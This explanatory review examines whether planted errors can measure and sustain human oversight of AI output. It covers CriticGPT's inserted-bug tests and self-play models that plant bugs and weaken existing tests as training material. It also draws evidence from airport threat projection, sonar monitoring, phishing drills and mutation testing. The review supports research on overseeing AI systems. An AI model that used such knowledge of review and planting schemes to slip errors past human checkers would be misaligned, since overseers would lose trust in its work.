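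Contractors also reviewed altered code themselves, as a human comparison. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The paper shows these catch rates only in a bar chart without printed values. Raters also preferred the AI critiques to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time.

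The comparison isn't entirely even. The contractors who planted the bugs had tried to remove the ones an AI critic always found, which should have made the test harder for the AI critics. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had been trained on the same kind of bug. But ChatGPT beat the contractors without that training, so training on planted bugs can't be the whole explanation.

McAleese and colleagues looked through the contractors' reviews for reasons. The main one was that contractors working alone made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the Python libraries in question, and some bugs were difficult. The researchers acknowledge that some people could surely outperform these models. The contractors were typical of the people whose ratings OpenAI relied on, so they are the right comparison for OpenAI but not for a team of specialists.

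### Results on natural bugs

The researchers had a second test set, made up of ChatGPT's own mistakes. In each case, a contractor had given the answer a low rating during normal work and described a clear problem. Raters compared critiques of these answers without knowing who or what had written them:

| Comparison | Preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
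| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

The usual 95 per cent intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still lie above 50 per cent. Two of the results round to 63 per cent and are easy to confuse. The paper's summary reports the preference for CriticGPT over people, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT.

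The same announcement states that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that raters preferred the assisted critiques in 60 per cent of comparisons. Because raters also considered style and false claims, the figure does not measure how often people with help found more bugs.

Contractors with AI help used CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unaided contractors. The contractors seem to have contributed mostly by removing bad comments, though they missed some of the invented problems.

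### Answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". Most of these weren't about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers.

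The 24 per cent applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6 per cent appears to come from flawless-rated answers in general, so the difference doesn't mean that critiques made people four times better at finding errors. Suppose a second rater without a critique would downgrade 60 of 1,000 flawless-rated answers. If the critic flags 250 answers, including those 60, raters will downgrade 24 per cent of the flagged answers even if they learn nothing from the critiques. The critic would still be useful, because OpenAI could use its flags to choose which answers to check again.

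Nobody had planted errors in these answers, so there was no record to check the contractors' judgements against. A plausible but mistaken critique may have persuaded some of them to downgrade a good answer.

### A test in which critiques did not help

In competition programming, researchers can identify incorrect programs without planting bugs, because each problem comes with tests that a correct program must pass. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of AI-written programs, one that passed and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic gave them no significant help.

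The researchers had sampled many programs to get any that solved such hard problems. They suspect that the bugs in the failed programs were too subtle for a critic that produced only one critique. A better critic might do better on this test, but the result is a reason not to assume that success on inserted bugs carries over to the hardest bugs that a model makes on its own.

### How the two sets of bugs differed

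The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs and harder for people to find. McAleese and colleagues measured difficulty by how often raters judged a contractor's critique comprehensive, which happened more often with the natural bugs.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the natural bugs were collected. If ChatGPT makes 100 mistakes and raters notice 40, only those 40 can enter the set, which leaves out the 60 that people find hardest to notice. Human reviewers therefore look better on these bugs than they would on all of ChatGPT's mistakes, which may be one reason the preference for AI critiques fell from more than 80 per cent on inserted bugs to 63 per cent on natural ones. The inserted bugs aren't representative of ChatGPT's mistakes either.

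McAleese and colleagues say a key issue was that the inserted bugs were "quite different" from natural errors. Training made the issue worse, because the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search step, its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, even though it missed fewer inserted bugs, so a test on inserted bugs alone would have shown an improvement.

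The test was also narrow in that the answers were short and a reviewer could usually point to an inserted bug in one place, whereas a fault in a large program may involve many files. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data and therefore ChatGPT, but they did not test this because training models with and without the critic would have been too expensive.

### What replaced CriticGPT

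OpenAI later trained a code reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs. Its makers accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

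P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false one wastes another 15. A comment with a 60 per cent chance of being correct saves 20 minutes on average (36 − 10 − 6), while one with a 20 per cent chance loses 10 minutes (12 − 10 − 12). A critic would get credit for either comment under critique-bug inclusion if it mentioned the planted bug.

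Trębacz and colleagues describe tests on naturally occurring problems instead of inserted bugs. One test used problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones even with little computing time, though it did better on code written by people than on code written by AI. The researchers acknowledge that this test includes only problems that were already known.

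Developers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. This is evidence that many comments are worth making, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer failed to mention. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer approved changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figures. They warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

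A weak reviewer can catch every inserted bug if the bugs are easy to find. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a trial at the telecoms company in which an AI reviewer found the planted bugs in all 15 code snippets. The bugs were relatively easy to catch, and with only 15 snippets the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 80 to 100 per cent. Describing the unsatisfactory reviews, four developers said that they sometimes just explained the code, three that they focused on irrelevant areas and two that they were factually wrong.

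Other recent critics don't rely on inserted bugs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic using the results of running the code, but this requires an automated test for every training problem, which documentation, for example, doesn't have. Planted errors work for documentation too, because a person can record what they changed. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics to advise a coding agent while it works. In one case, the critic detected that the agent was repeating a step and using the wrong tool, and ten steps later the agent submitted a correct repair. Researchers can test the repair without planting a bug, but a working repair doesn't show whether the critic would help a human reviewer.

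### Models that insert the bugs

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert subtle bugs, hoping these would be closer to a model's usual mistakes than the bugs paid contractors insert. Researchers have since trained models to insert bugs, but mainly to produce practice material for coding agents. McAleese and colleagues didn't release their own bugs, so other researchers have had to make new collections or use existing ones such as *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which contains annotated errors for research on overseeing AI.

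In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single model learns both to insert bugs and to repair them. To insert a bug, it explores a code repository and works out how to run the tests. It then writes the faulty change, a set of tests that define the bug, and a second change that weakens the existing tests. When simply told to insert a bug, the model made superficial one-line changes. A company that asks a model for planted errors without further guidance may get similarly superficial ones.

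*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a stronger "teacher" model that also tries to repair each bug. The most useful bugs are ones that the teacher can repair but the "student" can't yet repair reliably. In one selected example, the student fixed each of two versions of a bug in two of four attempts. The teacher fixed the version from an untrained bug inserter in one of four attempts, and the version from a trained inserter in all four. Someone comparing human reviewers could choose planted errors in the same way, keeping those that experts nearly always find and ordinary reviewers sometimes miss. The resulting catch rate would depend on that choice, so it wouldn't apply to errors in general.

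Bugs made by a model can look real. *SWE-Synth* (2025) showed a mixture of real and model-made bugs to 11 people with Python experience. Of their 377 judgements, 55 per cent were correct, hardly better than guessing. The participants recognised 65 per cent of the real bugs but only 45 per cent of the model-made ones, partly because they answered "real" about 60 per cent of the time. However, a realistic-looking bug can still be much easier or harder to find than a natural one.

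The accidental bugs in *BugPilot*, which arose while an agent was adding features, are also good training material for coding agents. Agents trained on 1,200 of them did 2 per cent better than agents trained on 3,000 bugs from other collections. Such bugs could be useful for testing human reviewers too, although the collection leaves out any that the automated tests didn't detect.

How bugs are inserted can affect whether they are harder or easier than natural ones. People found the bugs inserted by OpenAI's contractors harder than the mistakes that had been noticed in ChatGPT's output. In *RTLReviewBench*, which inserted bugs by making mechanical changes to chip designs, AI reviewers missed 9 of 504 inserted bugs but 28 of 504 bugs that AI models had made in the same designs.

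## Whether planted errors keep reviewers alert

An altered revenue figure measures how well an analyst checks a brief, but it may also make the analyst check the next one better. It could do so in four ways, each with a different prediction about how long the improvement would last after the manager stops planting errors:

| How planting could help | What changes | How long it should last afterwards |
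|---|---|---|
| More errors to find | The analyst expects errors and looks for them | Until the analyst notices that errors have become rare again |
| Feedback after a miss | The analyst learns what to check, or tries harder | As long as the analyst remembers the lesson; extra effort probably fades sooner |
| Knowledge of being tested | The analyst checks because any brief may be a test | As long as the analyst believes the tests continue |
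| Practice | The analyst gets better at finding wrong figures | Skill fades gradually without use |

Expecting errors or tests will probably also cause more false alarms, because it lowers the analyst's threshold for flagging an error. Practice and useful feedback should instead improve the analyst's ability to tell errors from correct work.

### Projected weapons at airport checkpoints

Airports have the most experience with planting. Their security screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs and guns that almost never appear, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Threat image projection gives screeners more to find by adding stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags.

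The idea of planting errors to keep reviewers alert predates AI-generated work. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals among the real ones to help radar monitors and factory inspectors.

In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, Fobes and McAnulty (1995) explained to the US Federal Aviation Administration why projection should work. A screener who never sees a bomb stops expecting one and needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The screener then misses more bombs, which makes bombs seem rarer still. Fobes and McAnulty expected projected threats to break this cycle, and they also expected screeners to benefit from feedback and from practice with varied threats.

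They planned to test this at Los Angeles International Airport by comparing how well two groups of working screeners, one with projection and one without, detected homemade bombs. The comparison could show whether projection improves detection, but not which of the four effects was responsible. The document is only a plan and has no results.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how projection worked at a European airport. The software picked about 1 bag in 34 and placed a threat at a random position in its image. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and a message immediately showed whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener checked the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the bag. Screeners also get a message when they miss a projection. In the European Union, screeners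 whose catch rate falls below a set level must have more training.

Airports can plant threats far more often than errors can be planted in written work, because a projected threat exists only on the screen and is easy to withdraw. If a screener misses a projected gun, the bag never contained one, but if an analyst misses an altered figure, the approved brief stays wrong until someone corrects it. The average screener saw 345 projections in six months, while a doctor in the patient-email example from Hunter and colleagues would see about 11 planted errors in a year.

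### What the airport data show

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners between 2015 and 2019. The average catch rate rose over the four years, as one would expect if projection gave screeners useful practice. But the airport may also have trained or selected its screeners better, or the screeners may have come to recognise the projected images. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of every item, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. A screener who stayed for four years would have seen many items several times. Every screener worked with projection, so nobody can tell how well they would have done without it.

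Projection doesn't prevent attention from falling during a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study of projection data from working screeners. When the workload was high, the catch rate dropped by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. Again there was no comparison group, so the rate might have fallen further without projections. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection*, archived in 2009, states that the projections keep officers "focused and attentive" but gives no data.

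The European airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In 1,184 tests, screeners caught 79 per cent of the items. Those who caught more projected threats also caught more real items. A screener whose catch rate on projections was one standard deviation above average had about 46 per cent higher odds of catching a real item, which would raise a catch rate of 79 per cent to about 85 per cent. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

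The agreement with covert tests supports using projections to compare screeners, but it doesn't show that projections keep them alert. A skilled screener would do well on both tests even if projections had no effect on alertness. A screener who catches 90 per cent of projections also may not find 90 per cent of real threats, since screeners did worse on the covert tests.

Some projections are also easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for such flaws, they practise the wrong skill. But the effect on catch rates seems to be small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi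 and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* and found that threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage were easier to spot. They estimated that without such images the airport's miss rate on projections would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

Frequent planting can also teach people that every error is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has only seen projected threats may assume a bag is safe when the message shows that no threat was projected. They recommend covert tests partly for this reason. An analyst who reports a wrong figure and learns that nobody planted it could likewise assume the figure is correct.

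### Extra signals and feedback in sonar monitoring

Experiments with sonar operators provide better evidence that planting can counter a decline in vigilance over a long watch. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* describes five experiments in which people watched a display for signs of a target. In the experimental condition, the researchers added artificial signals and gave feedback on performance.

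People with the added signals and feedback detected targets much faster. The benefit generally grew with time on watch, when any decline in performance would otherwise be worst. They spent more time looking at the search display and reported targets on weaker evidence. They raised somewhat more false alarms but quickly recognised most of them. They also became more efficient at detecting targets, so they weren't just reporting more of everything. The last experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators.

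The researchers showed that the higher number of signals alone could not explain the improvement, so feedback may have mattered too. But they gave the added signals and feedback as one treatment, and measured the benefit while the treatment was running. The benefit could have disappeared on the next watch without the treatment.

Diaz and Hancock write in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that feedback improves performance on watching tasks, but that researchers don't know whether people use the information or simply become more motivated. If feedback teaches the analyst to compare the year in the brief with the year in the filing, it may help for months, but if it only makes the analyst try harder, the manager will probably have to keep giving it.

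Reviewing a brief is also different from watching a sonar display. A target can appear on the display at any moment, and an operator who looks away may miss it. An analyst can reread a paragraph, but judging whether it is true may require opening another document. Reading only the draft, however closely, won't reveal that a revenue figure differs from the filing.

### Training with automation failures

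An employer can let people experience failures of an automated system during training instead of planting errors in live work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 participants, who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice. The training reduced the risk of accepting a false diagnosis but did not remove it. Because the experiment was small, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

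Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) looked at a longer interval in *Experience of automation failures in training*. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. One group trained with an aid that always worked, one with an aid that sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis, and one with an aid that sometimes failed to detect a fault. After training, the groups differed in how much they trusted the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

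People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They knew the aid could fail, but not that it could misdiagnose a fault. Similarly, an analyst who has met several planted omissions may learn to look for missing paragraphs and still accept a wrong figure. An employer who uses planted errors for training should therefore vary the types of error.

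Training may help people check more, but it doesn't make them immune to automation bias. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concluded that neither training nor instructions had prevented the bias, even in experts. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, starting with three wrong AI proposals didn't help participants either, although they got no feedback on those proposals.

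### Phishing simulations

Many employers already plant false material in ordinary work when they run phishing simulations. Staff who click the link in a fake email usually see a page that explains what they missed. Hunter and colleagues suggest that businesses could sell reliance drills the same way these simulations are sold.

The large trials of this practice are discouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who saw a training page after falling for a simulated email did not become more resistant to later ones, and the training seemed to make some of them more likely to fall for another. Perhaps the page reassured them that the company was dealing with the problem.

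In 2025, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reported a randomised trial at a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing emails to over 19,500 employees. Those assigned to training saw a lesson when they clicked, and a control group did not. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. For some kinds of lesson, employees who completed more lessons were more likely to fail later simulations. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Under 2 per cent of employees clicked on a request to update a password, but about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

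The result may have been weak because most people who saw a lesson spent a minute or less on it. A manager who shows an analyst the altered figure next to the filing would probably get more attention than a web page does. The analyst also knows that checking is the job, whereas most hospital staff open emails for other reasons.

Both trials compared simulations with and without a lesson. Everyone received the fake emails, so neither trial shows whether receiving them makes people more careful. Lain and colleagues found that employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months, but they had no comparable group without simulations. They also found that warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well. Cues that pointed to particular cases also helped doctors in the traffic-light trial. If an organisation can tell which items are suspicious, marking them may help more than reminding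 everyone to be careful.

### How skill fades behind a good checker

Alert reviewers can still miss an error if they have lost the skill to find it. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, examine what happens when an automated checker takes over the routine work. They worry that the checker will become unavailable, or that the work will change in a way it can't handle, and the organisation will then have to rely on its staff.

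In the model, an organisation's future checking skill is what remains of its current skill plus what staff gain from practice and training. While a good checker is working, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so an organisation that weighs the time practice takes against its benefit will provide less of it. This happens even though managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and count all the harm from missed errors.

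The calculation uses *d*′, the measure of how well someone can tell faulty items from sound ones. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up when squared:

*d*′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

The baseline is what people without special training could detect. Gan and Gan set it at 0.25 and hold false alarms at 5 per cent. They then let organisations with three different checkers choose how much practice to keep:

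| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution to *d*′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Human skill kept | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught with the checker | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, *d*′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16, or 16.73. That makes *d*′ about 4.1, and the organisation catches nearly every error. Without the checker, *d*′² is only 0.73, *d*′ falls to about 0.85, and the organisation misses almost four errors in five. It starts to rebuild its skill at once and has nearly caught up after ten periods, but the errors it missed in the meantime have gone through.

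These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't describe a real workplace. Gan and Gan chose the costs and the rate at which skill fades, and a "period" has no fixed length. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for people. If a checker instead made expert judgement more useful, for example by pointing out cases that only an expert could resolve, a better checker wouldn't necessarily weaken the staff's skill.

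There is some evidence that people's skills do decline. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at several centres. After doctors began using AI to help find growths called adenomas, the share of examinations without AI in which they found one fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience. This suggests that even people who were once very good need to keep practising.

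Some industries require regular practice. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they resume their duties. All operators also take an annual operating test.

A few planted errors can't replace that much practice. An analyst who meets one altered figure a month spends a few seconds noticing it. Any useful practice comes from checking all the other figures against the filings, which the analyst may do more thoroughly because one of them could be wrong.

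### Testing with the checker on and off

Gan and Gan would use planted errors mainly to check whether reviewers' skill is fading. In their test, the organisation plants errors in already verified work and mixes in sound items. The same people review new cases with and without the automated checker, and the organisation calculates *d*′² for each condition. Testing only with the checker on can't reveal a loss of skill, because the organisation with the least human skill in their model also had the best result.

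Suppose analysts have a *d*′² of 2.7 without the checker and 9.0 with it, a gain of 6.3. The organisation then scores the checker alone on the same cases. If its own *d*′² is also about 6.3, the analysts are using its evidence fully. If it is 10, 3.7 of that is lost. The analysts and the checker may be noticing the same things, or the analysts may be deferring to the checker and ignoring what they could see for themselves. The test measures the combined loss but can't separate the two causes.

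Repeating the tests shows how both scores change. If the analysts' unaided score falls, the organisation can compare the fall with records of how much they practised and trained. If the checker's score falls, the checker has become less reliable, perhaps because the work has changed, even if nobody has reported a fault.

The tests have to be large to detect a loss of skill. With 100 errors and 100 sound items, the standard error of *d*′² is about 0.8 for the organisation with the medium checker. A test of that size couldn't reliably detect one period without practice, when its skill would fall by only 0.37. Gan and Gan suggest using longer intervals, more cases or pooled results from many people.

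Gan and Gan propose introducing the checker to different teams in a random order to find out whether it causes the loss of unaided skill. Researchers would test every team's unaided skill beforehand and at intervals afterwards, and compare teams that already had the checker with teams still waiting for it. They would also assign training at random, separately from the checker, to see whether exercises can replace the lost practice. If unaided skill stayed stable despite less practice, or if cheap training preserved it, the problem would be smaller than the model implies.

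### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have tested whether planted errors keep reviewers of AI output alert. Hunter and colleagues outline one with at least 150 medical students. Each student would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- The control group answers without AI.
- The AI group gets advice written in advance by an AI model.
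- The drill group gets the same advice, except that someone alters it to be wrong on one or two questions that don't count towards the score. Students learn straight away how they did on these, then continue.

The researchers would count the questions that more students answered correctly in the control group than in the AI group, because the AI advice seems to have done harm on those questions. They would then compare the drill group with the control group in the same way. A clearly lower count for the drill group would mean that the drill had reduced over-reliance. They would also compare total scores, because students who rejected good advice after a drill could do worse overall. The drill would be a convincing success if the drill group had a lower count than the AI group and at least as high a total score.

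The count is a noisy measure. Even if the AI advice had no effect, chance would put the control group ahead on nearly half of the questions. Recording how often students accept the advice when the AI model has made a natural error would be more direct. Suppose each student meets ten such errors, and students in the AI group accept 60 per cent of them. The trial would need about 74 students per group to detect a fall to 50 per cent, using the sample-size formula used earlier for the checklist and the same correlation of 0.1 within each student's results. Fifty per group would be enough to detect a fall to 45 per cent, but that is a large effect to expect from one or two drills.

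Hunter and colleagues also mention an optional fourth group, which would get the altered advice but no feedback. Comparing it with the drill group would show what the feedback adds, which neither the airport data nor the sonar experiments can do. The trial would last only an hour, so it couldn't show whether the benefit lasts until the next day. To find out, researchers would have to bring the students back a week and a month later, plant no errors, and count how many of the AI model's own errors they accept.

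## Whether catch rates on planted errors hold for natural ones

Transfer is the degree to which the catch rate on planted errors also applies to natural ones. Researchers could count how many of an AI model's own errors the medical students accept, but only because they would already know where those errors are. A manager who plants errors in live work doesn't know where the natural ones are, and so has to assume that the catch rate on planted errors applies to them too.

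Sometimes it fails simply because the mix of errors is different. Suppose the manager plants 30 errors in company briefs, ten of each of three types. The analyst catches 9 of the wrong figures, 7 of the wrong claims and 2 of the omissions, which is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent. But most of the AI model's own errors are omissions. The natural catch rate is then:

natural catch rate = sum over all types of (share of natural errors × catch rate for that type)

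| Type of error | Catch rate | Share of natural errors | Share × catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong claims | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Omissions | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Total | | 100% | 37% |

The analyst catches 60 per cent of planted errors but would catch only 37 per cent of natural ones, even if each planted error were as hard to find as a natural error of the same type.

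The 37 per cent is also uncertain because it depends mostly on how many of ten planted omissions the analyst caught. The analyst caught 2, which gives a Wilson interval of 6 to 51 per cent. The natural catch rate could therefore be from 27 to 59 per cent, even if the other two catch rates and all the shares were exactly right. It would be better to plant more omissions and fewer wrong figures, since the catch rate on wrong figures hardly affects the estimate.

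### Finding the natural shares

The formula needs each type's share of natural errors, which organisations seldom know. Litvak doesn't know how common his planted types are in real papers, and would ideally have experts classify the errors in a random sample of papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* he also describes a cheaper method, which is to count the natural errors of each type that reviewers find and divide each count by that type's catch rate.

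Suppose the analyst found 37 natural errors last year, made up of 9 wrong figures, 14 wrong claims and 14 omissions. Dividing by the catch rates gives an estimated 10 wrong figures, 20 wrong claims and 70 omissions, a total of 100 errors. This is Mills's calculation done separately for each type. When a catch rate is low, a small change in it changes the estimate a lot. If the analyst had caught one planted omission instead of two, the estimate would be 140 omissions instead of 70, and the natural catch rate would be 22 per cent instead of 37. Litvak points out that the method does not work at all for types that no reviewer catches.

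The right share for each type of planted error also depends on which errors matter. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Omissions accounted for most of the errors, as in the figures that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, but 44 per cent of the hallucinations could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7 per cent of the omissions. Applying these percentages to the *Flow-by-Flow* figures gives serious hallucinations in about 0.65 per cent of note sentences and serious omissions in about 0.58 per cent of transcript sentences. The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a clinic that cares mainly about serious errors should probably weight the two types much more equally than their raw frequencies suggest.

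The shares can change when the AI system changes. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI omitted less than clinicians did but hallucinated more, and that products differed. A clinic that switches products would have to estimate the shares again, even if the same clinicians check the notes.

### Differences that reweighting can't correct

Reweighting assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to catch. Suppose each planted omission removes a whole paragraph, while the AI model tends to leave out a single qualifying clause. If the analyst catches 20 per cent of the planted omissions but only 5 per cent of the natural ones, the natural catch rate falls from 37 to about 27 per cent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* helps show how much such differences matter, because it grades the errors it injects by severity. The strongest AI reviewers found 57 to 73 per cent of the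 subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most of even the blatant ones.

Other differences mostly make the planted catch rate too high:

- The edit may leave traces, such as a change of style, that lead the reviewer to the error.
- Reviewers who know about the tests may check more carefully than they would without them.
- Planting raises the prevalence of errors, so reviewers may come to expect them.
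- The AI model may make types of error that nobody thought to plant.

Planted errors can also be too hard to find. The bugs that contractors inserted to test CriticGPT were harder for people to find than the natural bugs in the comparison. Andrews (2005) similarly found that hand-seeded faults in software testing seemed harder to detect than real ones.

Having a model write the errors may introduce a different bias. Nguyen and colleagues used one AI model to generate errors in papers and another to screen them. They warn that these models may miss the same kinds of errors as the AI reviewers being tested. The test would then contain mistakes that AI models easily spot and omit those a human expert would care about most. Checking that each error is valid doesn't solve this, because a valid error can still be unlike the ones that matter.

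Natural errors may also be concentrated where the right answer is unclear. Of the 110 faulty programs that Dong gave to AI auditors, 57 got past the first three groups of models. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of the 57, the written specification didn't settle what the program should have done. Dong presents this as an association found after the fact, and it rests on the AI raters' judgments. Still, a manager who plants an error needs to know the right answer, so planted errors will tend to leave out these cases.

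### Whether mutants stand in for real software faults

Software researchers have studied this question the longest, because they routinely use mutants, which are small mechanical changes to code, to judge a program's automated tests. The share of mutants that the tests detect is called the mutation score, and it is useful only if tests that detect more mutants also detect more real faults.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults in five Java programs. Developers had fixed these faults and usually added a test that exposed each one. Just and colleagues checked whether the tests detected more mutants with that test than without it. If they did, the fault was "coupled" to those mutants, and a programmer who had written tests to catch the mutants would probably have caught the fault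 too.

Existing mutation rules produced mutants coupled to 73 per cent of the real faults. Another 10 per cent would have needed new or stronger rules, and 17 per cent were not coupled to mutants at all. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when they ran the same amount of the program's code.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had not controlled for the number of tests. A larger set of tests will detect more mutants and more real faults because it contains more tests. When Papadakis and colleagues compared sets of the same size, in both C and Java programs, the correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults became weak. Sets with the very highest mutation scores (the share of mutants detected) still detected significantly more real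 faults, so mutants were a good guide to improving tests even though they were a poor predictor of how many real faults the tests would find.

The same problem could arise with people. Analysts who spend longer on each brief will probably catch more errors, both planted and natural. The planted catch rate would then predict the natural one across analysts, but it might not help in choosing between two analysts who spend the same time on each brief.

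Papadakis and colleagues also found that fewer than 1 per cent of the mutants behaved like the real faults. This is compatible with the 73 per cent that Just and colleagues report, because a fault may resemble only a few mutants out of thousands. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) applied a stricter measure of coupling to 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. A manager who picks errors at random from a large machine-made collection may therefore be testing reviewers mostly on errors unlike the ones that occur in practice.

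Other results are also mixed. Andrews concluded that mutants were similar to real faults. According to Papadakis and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla later used the same program and the same 38 faults but found only a weak correlation. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found evidence that mutants were coupled with serious faults that developers had fixed. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cautions that the standard rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faults in algorithms or data structures.

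One reason for the disagreement is that real faults are hard to collect. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 code changes that looked like bug fixes, but could reproduce and isolate only 357 of the faults. Someone had eventually noticed all 357.

### Tests written by AI models

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this research with tests written by AI. They had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code that had once contained a real bug. Two of the models were used in both a reasoning and a non-reasoning mode.

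Models whose tests detected more mutants on average also detected more real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, and it stayed between about 0.70 and 0.83 when Zhao and colleagues fixed the number of tests. But the comparison covers only 13 averages, and a common variant of the mutation score gave a weaker correlation of 0.49 that could have been due to chance. Within any one model, the mutation score was a poor predictor of which sets of tests would find a real bug.

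If people are similar, planted errors might help someone choose the best of several reviewers, but not decide which of the briefs that reviewer approved still contain errors and need checking again.

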